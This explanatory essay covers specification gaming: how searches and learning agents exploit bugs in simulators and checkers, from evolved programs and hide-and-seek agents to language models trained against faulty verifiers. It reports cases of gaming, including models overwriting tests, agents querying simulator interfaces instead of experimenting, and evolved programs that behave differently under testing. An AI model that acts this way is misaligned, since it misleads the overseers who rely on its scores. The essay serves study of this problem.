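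Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, and they seemed to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. The programs were creating so much force that the calculation for the moment the hook catches the cable overflowed, and the simulator sometimes calculated the force as zero. Zero force puts no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the program received a perfect score even though the landing would have been catastrophic.

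A 16-bit counter illustrates how a large number can become zero, although this example does not describe Feldt's code. The counter holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 and then rolls over to 0. Suppose it stores force in units of 10 newtons, and the cable must not bear more than 360 kilonewtons, or 36,000 units. A force of 400 kilonewtons is stored as 40,000, so the program correctly fails. But some much larger forces pass. At 655.36 kilonewtons, or 65,536 units, the counter reads 0, which is a perfect result. At 700 kilonewtons it reads 4,464, which looks like very gentle braking.

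The real mechanism was probably less simple than the rollover to zero that Lehman and colleagues describe. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, describes a later version of the experiment in which the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers. These consist of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and under the usual standard, one that grows too large becomes a special value for infinity instead of returning to zero. Lehman and colleagues call the case a floating-point overflow, but rolling over to zero is how whole-number counters behave.

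Two explanations could reconcile the two descriptions, though both are guesses. The simulator may have converted a floating-point force into a whole number at some point. Or it may have subtracted one infinite value from another, which gives a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is greater than something else comes out false. If the program recorded the largest force during a landing by starting at zero and replacing that maximum whenever a new force was greater, the maximum would then stay at zero. Feldt, who ran the experiment, is a co-author of the account in Lehman and colleagues, but the account does not identify the faulty line.

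In the later version, a program had to stop the aircraft within 335 metres and as close as possible to a target distance. It also had to keep the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons, the deceleration of the pilot below 2.8 times gravity, and the force on the hook within limits that depended on the aircraft. The fitness function added up penalties for breaking these rules, so a perfect program scored zero. An aircraft with no force on it would not stop, and the program would receive a heavy penalty for exceeding 335 metres. So if the 1997 experiment used similar rules, the simulator must have used one value of the force to slow the aircraft and another to score the stress.

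In the later experiment, Feldt evolved 400 programs and tested each on 10,000 landings. None ever exceeded the cable limit, and he suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. His explanation, that the cable was stronger than necessary, is more likely than a force calculation that loses very large values. Many programs did exceed the limits for the hook and the pilot, so the simulator was evidently recording excessive forces by then.

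Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, stresses that the software used to evaluate the programs must be free of errors because it is a "single point of failure". He wanted to produce many different programs for the same task, hoping that they would fail on different landings and that a majority could outvote the ones that were wrong. But if every program evolves against the same faulty force calculation in the simulator, they may all learn to brake too hard, in which case voting would not correct the error.

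### Over the wall and out of the arena

In the 2005 video game NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives (NERO), players train teams of robots that evolve while the game runs. The game encourages players to put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a peculiar wiggle that let them walk up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine the developers used, but do not explain the bug. After the developers dealt with it, the robots went around the walls.

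NERO's developers had not written the faulty code and may never have had a reason to look at it. A simulated wall stops a robot only when the collision code makes it do so, and players who place walls rely on that code without seeing it.

Researchers at OpenAI had similar trouble with a much larger experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, simulated the motion.

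The reward was simple and exact. The hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96 the seekers could not move, the hiders could prepare, and nobody received any reward. An agent that went outside a square of 18 by 18 metres received −10. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the two teams kept finding new ways to use them against each other, in this order:

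| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building shelters from boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the shelter and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the shelter on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
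| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that early versions of the arena had no edge. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers then added the penalty for leaving the arena and put walls around it.

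Accounts of this escape differ. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's findings, says it happened only in rare cases and the hiders took a box. Baker and colleagues also mention boxes. Their version is probably closer to the experiments they published, although an earlier build may have behaved as Dharna and colleagues describe. The difference matters a little because a strategy that always wins would have stopped all the others from developing, while a rare one would have been more of a nuisance.

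The hiders escaped without exploiting any error in the physics. They were out of sight, and the researchers had made the floor endless. The researchers had left out the usual rule that hide-and-seek takes place in a limited area. Dharna and colleagues still list the escape among weaknesses of the environment, because the researchers changed both the environment and the reward, but they note that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. In other runs, which had no walls and only one hider, Baker and colleagues saw hiders run away with a box as a movable shield. They counted this as a strategy, though a less sophisticated one. Similar behaviour is acceptable, then, as long as the agent stays in the arena.

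The agents found real collision errors as well. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This was a better defence than locking the ramp, since seekers could still climb a locked one. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. This sounds much like Sims's grasshoppers, although Packt Hub's summary does not explain where the upward push came from.

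Agents can also behave in surprising ways when the simulator works correctly. In a variant of Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. All of these moves followed the simulator's intended physics.

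### Is box surfing a bug?

Baker and colleagues thought the game would produce no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. More than 200 million games later, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. They then grabbed the box beneath them, rode it across the floor to the hiders' shelter and jumped in.

This happens because agents, which are spheres without legs, move by setting a horizontal force that the simulator applies to their bodies whether or not they are touching the ground. Grabbing a box ties the agent to it, so a force on the agent also pulls the box along.

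A person could not do this. Someone walking forwards pushes the ground backwards with their feet, but the ground is too heavy to move noticeably. Someone trying to walk on a light box on a slippery floor pushes the box backwards, and if they are strapped to the box, the two pushes cancel and nothing moves. The hide-and-seek simulator leaves out the backward push, which saves the researchers from having to simulate legs. The omission matters only when an agent stands on something light enough to move, which hardly ever happens until the seekers have learned to climb.

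Baker and colleagues speak of small inaccuracies in the design of the environment, which seems a better description of box surfing than calling it a bug in the physics simulator, as Dharna and colleagues do. MuJoCo received a horizontal force on an agent tied to a box and correctly calculated that both would move. The code that supplied the force worked as the researchers describe. A drone can move in the same way, dragging a box it grips without touching the ground, because its propellers push against the air. Surfing is impossible only for agents that are supposed to walk, and the simulator doesn't include that requirement.

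So this is a modelling choice that failed outside the situations the researchers made it for, much like the carbon model that allowed all the atoms to sit at one point. The ramps that went through the wall are more clearly a bug, since a solid wall should block a ramp under any reading of the game.

Switching off the force that moves an agent whenever it is off the ground would stop the surfing, but it would also stop seekers from walking across the top of a box, which a person can do. A more realistic fix would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. An agent could then still walk across a box that stays put, but it couldn't travel by grabbing a loose box and pushing.

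The researchers left surfing in the published game, and the hiders eventually learned to counter it by locking every box before they built their shelter. Their reward kept falling even after that, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. The reward was therefore a poor guide to what the agents were doing. Baker and colleagues tracked the strategies through other measurements, such as how far the boxes moved, where surfing showed up as only a slight increase.

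The hide-and-seek paper presents surfing as the fifth of six strategies that emerged from competition, but later lists it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should avoid. Surfing fully counts as evidence that competition alone can drive agents to ever more elaborate tactics, because the seekers found a new tactic and the hiders responded. Only the first four strategies count as skills that might be useful to a walking robot. The sixth, locking all the boxes, is physically sound, but it would mostly waste the hiders' time against opponents that cannot surf.

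## Why does search find bugs that players and testers miss?

Search tries far more candidates than any tester can, and it keeps whatever scores well, whether through skill or a fault in the checker. The hide-and-seek agents began surfing on boxes only after about 380 million games. A tester playing one game a minute, day and night, would need more than 700 years to play that many.

People can also find obscure bugs when they search hard enough. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible, and some replay the same few minutes for years to save a fraction of a second. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) mentions a glitch in Super Mario Bros. that a speedrunner discovered 40 years after the game came out. Millions of ordinary players had missed it, presumably because they had no reason to do whatever triggers it.

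### Ten false accepts for every success

Some invented numbers show how a rare bug can dominate the results of a search. Suppose that the search generates candidates at random. Each candidate has a chance p of truly succeeding and a chance q of passing through a bug in the checker. The genuine share of all passes is then

p / (p + q).

If p is 1 in a million and q is 1 in 100,000, the checker classifies 99.999% of candidates correctly, but the genuine share of those it passes is only 1/11, or about 9%.

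If one random candidate in 100,000 triggers the bug, a tester who tries 10,000 of them has just under a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000). A search over ten million candidates triggers the bug about 100 times and finds about ten real solutions.

The same bug does little harm when the task is easy. If one candidate in 100 truly succeeds, 99.9% of the passes are genuine, but if only one in 100 million does, 0.1% are. A checker can therefore work well for years on easy problems and then, with no change to its code, fail on the hard problems where people most want a search to discover something.

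Testers play normally and then try the awkward cases they can think of, which is a good way to find faults close to ordinary play. Search soon goes beyond ordinary play. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the shooting game Doom, and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games, and put out fireballs that had begun to form. These tricks do not work in the real game. The imitation was trained on recorded play and was unreliable in situations the recordings did not cover, and the search led the agent into those situations because they earned high scores.

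### Why the exploit is often easier to find

The formula doesn't require q to be larger than p, but Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the real goal, and simple behaviours are easier to hit by chance. Suppose a behaviour works only if several independent details are right, each with a 1 in 10 chance. A real solution with six such details has a 1 in a million chance, and an exploit with five has a 1 in 100,000 chance. An exploit that is just one detail simpler is therefore enough to produce the numbers above.

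In practice, an exploit can be much simpler than the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn within one lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The test always presented food and poison in turn, so a network could score highly by alternating between eating and not eating. A network that really learned would have needed many more working parts. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

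Another case comes from small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit. The agents learned to run their units out of the area where the research software controlled them. StarCraft's own computer player, which is fairly competent, then took over the units and fought for them. Rewards rose, and the researchers at first thought that the agents were learning to fight. Dharna and colleagues point out that winning as intended required precise control of each unit and coordination between agents, both of which are harder than leaving the area. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

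The calculation with p and q also assumes that every candidate is random, which is roughly true only at the start of a search. Once something passes, the search tries more candidates like it. If half of these also pass, the chance of a pass rises from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2. This helps real solutions as much as exploits, so whichever comes first has a large advantage. In the example, the first pass is an exploit ten times out of eleven. A pass-or-fail checker then can't steer the search elsewhere, because no other candidate can score higher.

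### When the highest score wins

With a pass-or-fail checker and random candidates, a longer search produces more passes, but the share of passes that are genuine stays at 9%. A longer search does more damage when the checker gives a score and the researchers keep only the best candidate.

Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and one candidate in a million triggers a bug worth 1,000 points. Among 1,000 candidates, the best honest one scores about 132, and the chance that any of them triggers the bug is only 0.1%. Among ten million, the best honest one scores about 153, only 21 points more, but at least one candidate almost certainly triggers the bug and outscores every honest one.

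These numbers are invented too, and scores earned without bugs may not follow a bell curve. But those scores are usually limited by something, such as the strength of a muscle or the number of levels an agent can complete in the time available. The gains from bugs often have no comparable limit. An integration error can add energy at every time step. Most of Go-Explore's best routes in Montezuma's Revenge exploited a treasure room that never ran out of gems.

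### A bug must be within reach

A bug has no effect on a search that never triggers it. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers often train agents to find the Oracle, a character located somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier learning methods often failed at this task. Dharna and colleagues report that Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a method called Motif, which gave the agent extra rewards based on a language model's ratings of apparent progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts.

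The recordings showed that the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating a yellow mold causes hallucinations in the game, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The rule was to reach the Oracle, but the reward code checked only the picture, so it recorded a success.

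Earlier algorithms could have used the same bug, but none had found it. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent explored more thoroughly and so reached rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a stronger search may find bugs in a checker even when weaker searches found none.

The exploit must also earn more reward than the intended behaviour the agent could learn instead. When OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft in 2022, some agents learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the game had filled the crafting grid. The item then appeared in the inventory and the reward code counted it, although the agent had not made it and could not use it. These agents got stuck because they needed a real crafting table to make a pickaxe.

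The agents that got stuck had started from a model that imitated a broad collection of human gameplay videos. Agents that started from a version specialised in the first few minutes of play did not get stuck. The researchers attribute this to the specialised version's stronger habits of gathering materials and crafting properly, which led its agents to tasks such as mining that gave more reward and that fake items could not help with. This explanation is plausible, but it seems to rest on comparing the two starting models rather than on directly testing the cause.

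### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers rarely know how often a natural bug comes up or exactly how much reward it gives, so they learn more from bugs they plant themselves. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports three results from one such experiment. A checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove a language model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a bug that triggered a false accept only half the time.

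Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these perfectly, so they could compare each model's true accuracy with the faulty checker's rewards.

In each of the 500 training steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 questions, and the checker gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for its group of four, and less likely if it was below. Afterwards, the researchers tested each trained model on 500 new questions, with 16 answers to each.

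The 85.6% and 0.6% figures come from two separately trained copies of Qwen. Before training, the model gave the right answer about 21% of the time. Training with a correct checker raised this to 85.6%, while training with the "python" fault lowered it to 0.6%, so the model lost nearly all of its initial accuracy. OLMo started at 16.2% and reached 93.5% with the correct checker, 54.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 2.0% with the "python" fault.

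The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. "Certainly" is a natural way to begin a correct answer, and the model mostly added it to answers whose arithmetic was right. Soon almost every answer contained the word and received a reward of 1. None of the four answers in a group was then above the average, so the model had nothing more to learn from. "Python" led the model to write a short program and then invent its output, because it could not run the program. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

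Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, training one model for each. These four phrases show how much the starting frequency can matter:

| Phrase the checker wrongly rewarded | Share of answers containing it before training | True accuracy of those answers | Final true score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Above average | 0.68 |
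| "add the first" | 5.1% | Above average | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Below average | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Below average | 0.89 |

The last two phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers, yet one ruined the model and the other did almost no harm. This may be partly because the phrases appeared at different rates. If answers to the same question are roughly independent, a phrase that appears in 12.8% of answers will show up in about 42% of groups of four, and one that appears in 5.9% will show up in about 22%. The model therefore had fewer chances to learn the rarer phrase before its honest answers improved. Luck may also have played a part, since there was only one training run per phrase.

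Another test used the same faulty checker but started from a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the bug that had ruined the other models had no effect.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

The researchers also tried checkers that made random mistakes. Qwen still reached 82.2% with one that passed half of all wrong answers. Correct answers always earned 1 from this checker, and wrong ones earned 0.5 on average, whatever words they contained, so Qwen could earn more only by giving correct answers.

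Gupta and Joshi express this with a simple formula. If a checker randomly accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − a − b.

In the example, J is 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Learning slows as J shrinks, but it still goes in the right direction as long as J is above zero. The formula fails for a bug that the model can trigger deliberately, because the value of a then depends on what the model does and can rise from close to zero to nearly 1 during training.

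In one comparison, a checker with fewer false accepts produced worse models, especially with OLMo. Egashira and colleagues first had the checker accept any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. They then stopped it accepting near misses on one side. They suggest that the first version pushed the model equally in both directions, while the second pushed it steadily towards answers that were too high or too low.

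Some faults are hard to exploit even when a model encounters them often. In another experiment, the checker passed wrong answers if their length was in a certain range. Models rarely learned to produce answers in that range reliably, and in most cases the fault only slowed training. Ranges near 300 tokens (words or word fragments) did more harm, probably because ordinary correct answers were about that long.

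False rejects had milder effects. The most extreme checker rejected every answer in English, even when the arithmetic was right. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Egashira and colleagues had planted only the rule against English, not the weakness in that software.

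These results cover only one kind of arithmetic, and the researchers chose the errors. They found similar patterns with other training methods, with three random starting points, and with a model with 32 billion parameters. Natural bugs may still be harder to exploit than planted words. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the rewards during training, but the model's accuracy on other problems did not change, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

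### How reliable must an exploit be?

The false accept that worked half the time was the same "python" fault, but Egashira and colleagues had reduced the chance that the checker would wrongly accept an answer containing the word. When that chance was 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen got worse at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the level of normal training. When the chance was 50%, the model did not exploit the fault, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker.

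A low "conditional advantage" can't explain the 50% result, although Gupta and Joshi say it does. Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage as how much better or worse than average the answers with the trigger do under the correct checker, so it doesn't change with how often the faulty checker accepts those answers.

A comparison of rewards fits the results better. An answer with invented Python output is almost always wrong, so its average reward is the chance s that the fault works. The average reward of an honest answer is the model's accuracy. The exploit earns a higher average reward as long as s is higher than the accuracy, which is always the case when s is 100%. When s is 80%, honest answers earn more once the model can add with over 80% accuracy. When s is 50%, the model reaches that point much sooner.

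In the 50% run, Qwen's honest accuracy probably passed one half early in training, before the model had learned to rely on the fault. The untrained model already got 53% of the sums right when the researchers made its choice of words less random. This may explain why the exploit did not spread early in the run, even though Qwen was then getting only about 21% right. The explanation is an inference from the published figures, and Egashira and colleagues do not test it.

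The comparison also shows why a much less reliable exploit can win in a game. In the arithmetic task, no answer can earn more than 1, so an exploit has to work often to beat good honest answers. In Q*bert, the fault is worth nearly a million points, so exploiting it in only about 2% of games would beat the second network's average of 16,673. This calculation applies only if the search compares averages, but the Freiburg search ranked its copies by single games.

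In evolution, an exploit can also spread when it fails half the time, if the successes leave enough offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the new program's speed in a separate test and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent.

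The programs' speed went up anyway. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. He made the inputs vary as they did outside the test, but speeds still rose. Certain tasks made a program run faster, and the programs now performed them only some of the time. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and half of the survivors would then copy themselves faster. Even a few fast survivors soon outnumbered the rest. Ofria finally tracked speeds along each line of descent and removed any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

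### Searchers that can read

The agents and evolving programs described so far found bugs by trial and error. A language-model agent can sometimes read the checker's code, or infer how the checker works from its file names and error messages. It can then write a candidate that targets the fault. In the earlier example, q might rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, and a handful of attempts would be enough.

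The same ability also raises p, because a model that understands a checker is probably better at the task. Which of the two rises more presumably depends on how hard the task is and how much of the checker the model has access to. A very hard task with an open checker seems to be the worst combination.

*CausalGame* (2026) documents such a case. It tests whether language-model agents can work out cause and effect by running experiments in simulated games. In one version, the agent could type commands on the computer where it worked. The strongest coding model in the test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, often sent requests to the simulator's interface instead of investigating the game. In one session, it worked out from the name of a data field that conditions would change later in the game, a trap it was meant to discover through experiments. In some sessions, agents tried to reset the game with an administrator's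 command after a failed submission.

The fault here was a leak in the interface, and the simulated world seems to have worked correctly. The leak was not very well hidden, but a random search over game moves would never have found it, because it has no access to the names of data fields.

Published cases from games and simulators still seem to be rare, but programming provides more evidence. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) notes that models have overwritten tests, replaced scoring functions and ended programs early to pass. A model's training may matter as well as what it can read. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model trained with more reinforcement learning.

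A language model may also remember known glitches. Players have described the bugs of famous games in detail, and much of this is probably in the models' training data. Fujinuma and colleagues had more than ten models try to finish nine games, or parts of them, as fast as possible. In their main results, no agent used a glitch.

Familiarity with a famous game did not clearly help in other ways. Fujinuma and colleagues gave ten models a complete recorded run of the opening of Pokémon and asked them to shorten it. None shortened it by more than 1%. On Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous game, the best two models shortened the run they received by 6.9% and 5.9%. This is not a clean test of memory, because the two games had different starting runs and four of the ten models never produced a run that reached the goal in Tuxemon. A model that has read a description of a glitch may also still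 be unable to perform it. Many glitches work only if the player presses a button on exactly the right frame, and an agent may have to find that frame by trial and error.

The number of attempts therefore still matters. On a level of the platform game SuperTux, the models started from a slow run of 9,498 frames and had 200 turns to improve it. With one scored attempt per turn, no model shortened the run by more than 12%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only got it down to 9,428 frames. With up to 200 scored attempts per turn, the same model reached 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record.

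Models that started from nothing did surprisingly well even with one attempt per turn, and five of the six finished the level in 1,918 to 2,432 frames. The models that started from a slow run had apparently stayed close to its route. A search that starts from a working solution may likewise miss a bug that lies far from that solution.

On a level of Super Mario Land, the model GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the human record after about 220,000 scored attempts in 114 hours. With that many attempts, a model that has learned roughly where a glitch occurs would have a realistic chance of finding the exact frame.

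## When does a cheap checker lead to real discoveries?

The long searches that turn up glitches can also turn up things that are new and correct. Wei put the case for this most strongly in 2025. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he expects AI to solve "all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify". He names five conditions:

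- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalable to verify*: many solutions can go through the checker at the same time.
- *Low noise*: verification is "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible".
- *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

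The argument rests largely on the number of checks a search can run. If a check takes one second, 1,000 processors can run more than 30 million in nine hours, and each one gives the search a little more information about what works. Wei adds that people can often make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing thorough tests for a programming problem. A search for a discovery also has to succeed only once. A method that solves one problem and fails on all the others is a disappointment in ordinary machine learning, but here it is very valuable if that problem is important and previously unsolved.

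Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks were easy to check and AI systems have so far solved them. This record is impressive but slightly circular as evidence about checkers, because a benchmark counts as "solved" when its own checker gives high scores.

### Does low noise rule out bugs?

On a strict reading, a checker with an exploitable bug fails the low-noise condition because it gives top scores to worthless candidates, so no failure in games or simulators counts against the law. But we can't know in advance whether a task meets the condition unless we know that the checker is right about every candidate a search might produce, and we usually don't know that.

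Low noise can also mean, more loosely, that scores and quality agree on average. That is not enough, though it is much easier to test, since one can carefully judge a sample of candidates by hand and compare the results with the scores.

The earlier bell-curve example, with its one-in-a-million bug worth 1,000 points, shows why. The bug adds 1,000² × 1/1,000,000 = 1 to the variance of the scores, which rises from 10² = 100 to 101. The correlation between score and true quality is then

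100 / √(100 × 101) ≈ 0.995.

Most researchers would be happy with a checker like that. If they tested it on a sample of 1,000 candidates, they would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no disagreement. But among ten million candidates, about ten trigger the bug, and these take the top ten places. The winner has a true quality of about 115, while the candidate in eleventh place, which doesn't trigger the bug, has a quality of about 153.

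So a search needs the checker to agree with true quality at the top of the ranking, and a correlation over all candidates hardly measures that. Random errors do less harm, as Egashira and colleagues found in their arithmetic experiments, because no candidate can reliably trigger them. Wei's condition is right if "solution quality" covers the extremes, but "correlated" is too weak a word for the agreement a search needs.

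### New moves in Go and poker

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, capture stones they completely surround, and at the end compare the areas they control. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The match became famous for move 37 of the second game, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from an early age to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line.

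Dharna and colleagues collected accounts from two members of the AlphaGo team. David Silver, who was at the match in Seoul, recalls that some players thought the operator who placed AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where the colleague explaining the game to the others paused, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, trained by playing itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the *joseki*, the standard sequences of corner moves that people had refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences nobody had known, and Silver says top players now study and use the new ones.

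In both cases, the checker applied a short set of public rules using only whole numbers and a board with 361 points. Any competent programmer can reimplement the rules from scratch and compare the two versions on recorded games. The match also tested the checker, because if the training software had miscounted territory, AlphaGo would have learned to win a slightly different game and would probably have lost to a human opponent under the real rules.

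A win does not prove that any single move was good. Silver thinks move 37 decided the game, but he helped build the program. The later behaviour of other players is better evidence. Lanctot cites a 2023 study which found that human players have improved by learning moves from Go programs. Players who copied a move that worked only because of a bug would have started losing.

Poker offers a similar case. In 2017 the program Libratus defeated top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em. With $100 in the pot, a human player would typically bet between $25 and $100, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Good players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the project, says that at the end of each day his team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, and they still lost. Overbets have since become much more common in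 high-stakes games, where people tried them for themselves with their own money.

### A mathematical construction that anyone can check

Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go into the next round. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in some.

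For many of the problems, each program searches for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, trying to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. Its score is the score of the best object it finds. A single evaluation can therefore take much longer than the few seconds in Wei's list. The evidence fits his condition about continuous rewards better. In a problem about cylinders that should all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting contacts, and found that this made the search faster and more successful.

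One of the problems is to find the smallest possible *Kakeya set*, which is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. Each point has three coordinates, which are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, so there are p³ points in total. The arithmetic wraps round, so p counts as 0. A line starts at one point and repeats the same step until it returns to the start. With p = 5, there are 125 points and 31 directions, with 25 parallel lines in each direction, so a program can check all 775 lines almost instantly and without rounding.

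AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this gives 53 points, and listing them by hand gives 53 as well.

It takes only school algebra to see why the construction works. The main part of the set consists of all points (x, y, z) for which two expressions,

x² + y + z + g and x² + y − z + g,

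are both squares in the wrap-around arithmetic, where g = (p − 1)/4. Consider a line that starts at (0, y₀, z₀) and moves by (1, b, c) at each step. After t steps, the first expression equals

t² + (b + c)t + (y₀ + z₀ + g).

We can choose the starting point so that the last bracket equals ((b + c)/2)². The whole expression then becomes (t + (b + c)/2)², which is a square at every step. We can do the same for the second expression, with b − c in place of b + c, because y₀ and z₀ can be chosen independently. The set therefore contains a line in every direction in which x changes, and two small extra pieces contain lines in the directions in which x stays fixed.

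Counting the points for every suitable prime is harder. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, which left infinitely many primes untested. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, derived formulas for the sizes, with proofs, and the mathematicians compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one three-dimensional case, they also had another system, AlphaProof, rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step.

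The four-dimensional case needed a different check. AlphaEvolve found a set with about

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

points, plus a remainder that grows no faster than p to the power of 1.5. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians went through the proof by hand. They had run the search themselves, so this check was independent of the evaluator's code but not of the team.

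These are real but modest discoveries. In both dimensions, the two largest terms match an earlier construction, and the improvement is in the smaller terms. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that people could have found but that would have taken them too long, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) suggests stating both the claim that a passed check supports and the stronger claim that it doesn't support. For programs and proofs, a passed check supports the claim that the candidate satisfies the stated constraints. In the Kakeya search, the evaluator supported a claim about the primes it had tried, and only the proofs supported the claim about all other primes.

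### Positive at every point tested

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in the set-up of problems instead of finding genuine solutions, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes came from a checker that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, although the condition was supposed to hold everywhere. Others came from unreliable answers from cheap language models.

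A simple function shows how such a leak works. Suppose that a function must be positive for every x from 0 to 1, and that the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Take

f(x) = (x − 0.05)² − 0.001.

Its value is 0.0015 at both 0 and 0.1 and 0.0215 at 0.2, and it keeps rising from there, so the checker accepts it. But its value is −0.001 at 0.05, and it is negative for every x between about 0.018 and 0.082, which is over 6% of the interval.

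People who make up functions to test the checker may rarely hit on one that dips just between two test points. A search will move towards such functions if they score well. Suppose that the task is to make the average value of a positive function as small as possible. An honest function has an average above zero. Now take

h(x) = 0.001 − M sin²(10πx),

where M is any large number. The sine is zero at every test point, so the checker sees 0.001 each time and accepts the function. Its true average is 0.001 − M/2, which is about −500 if M is 1,000. A larger M gives an even better score, so no honest function can compete.

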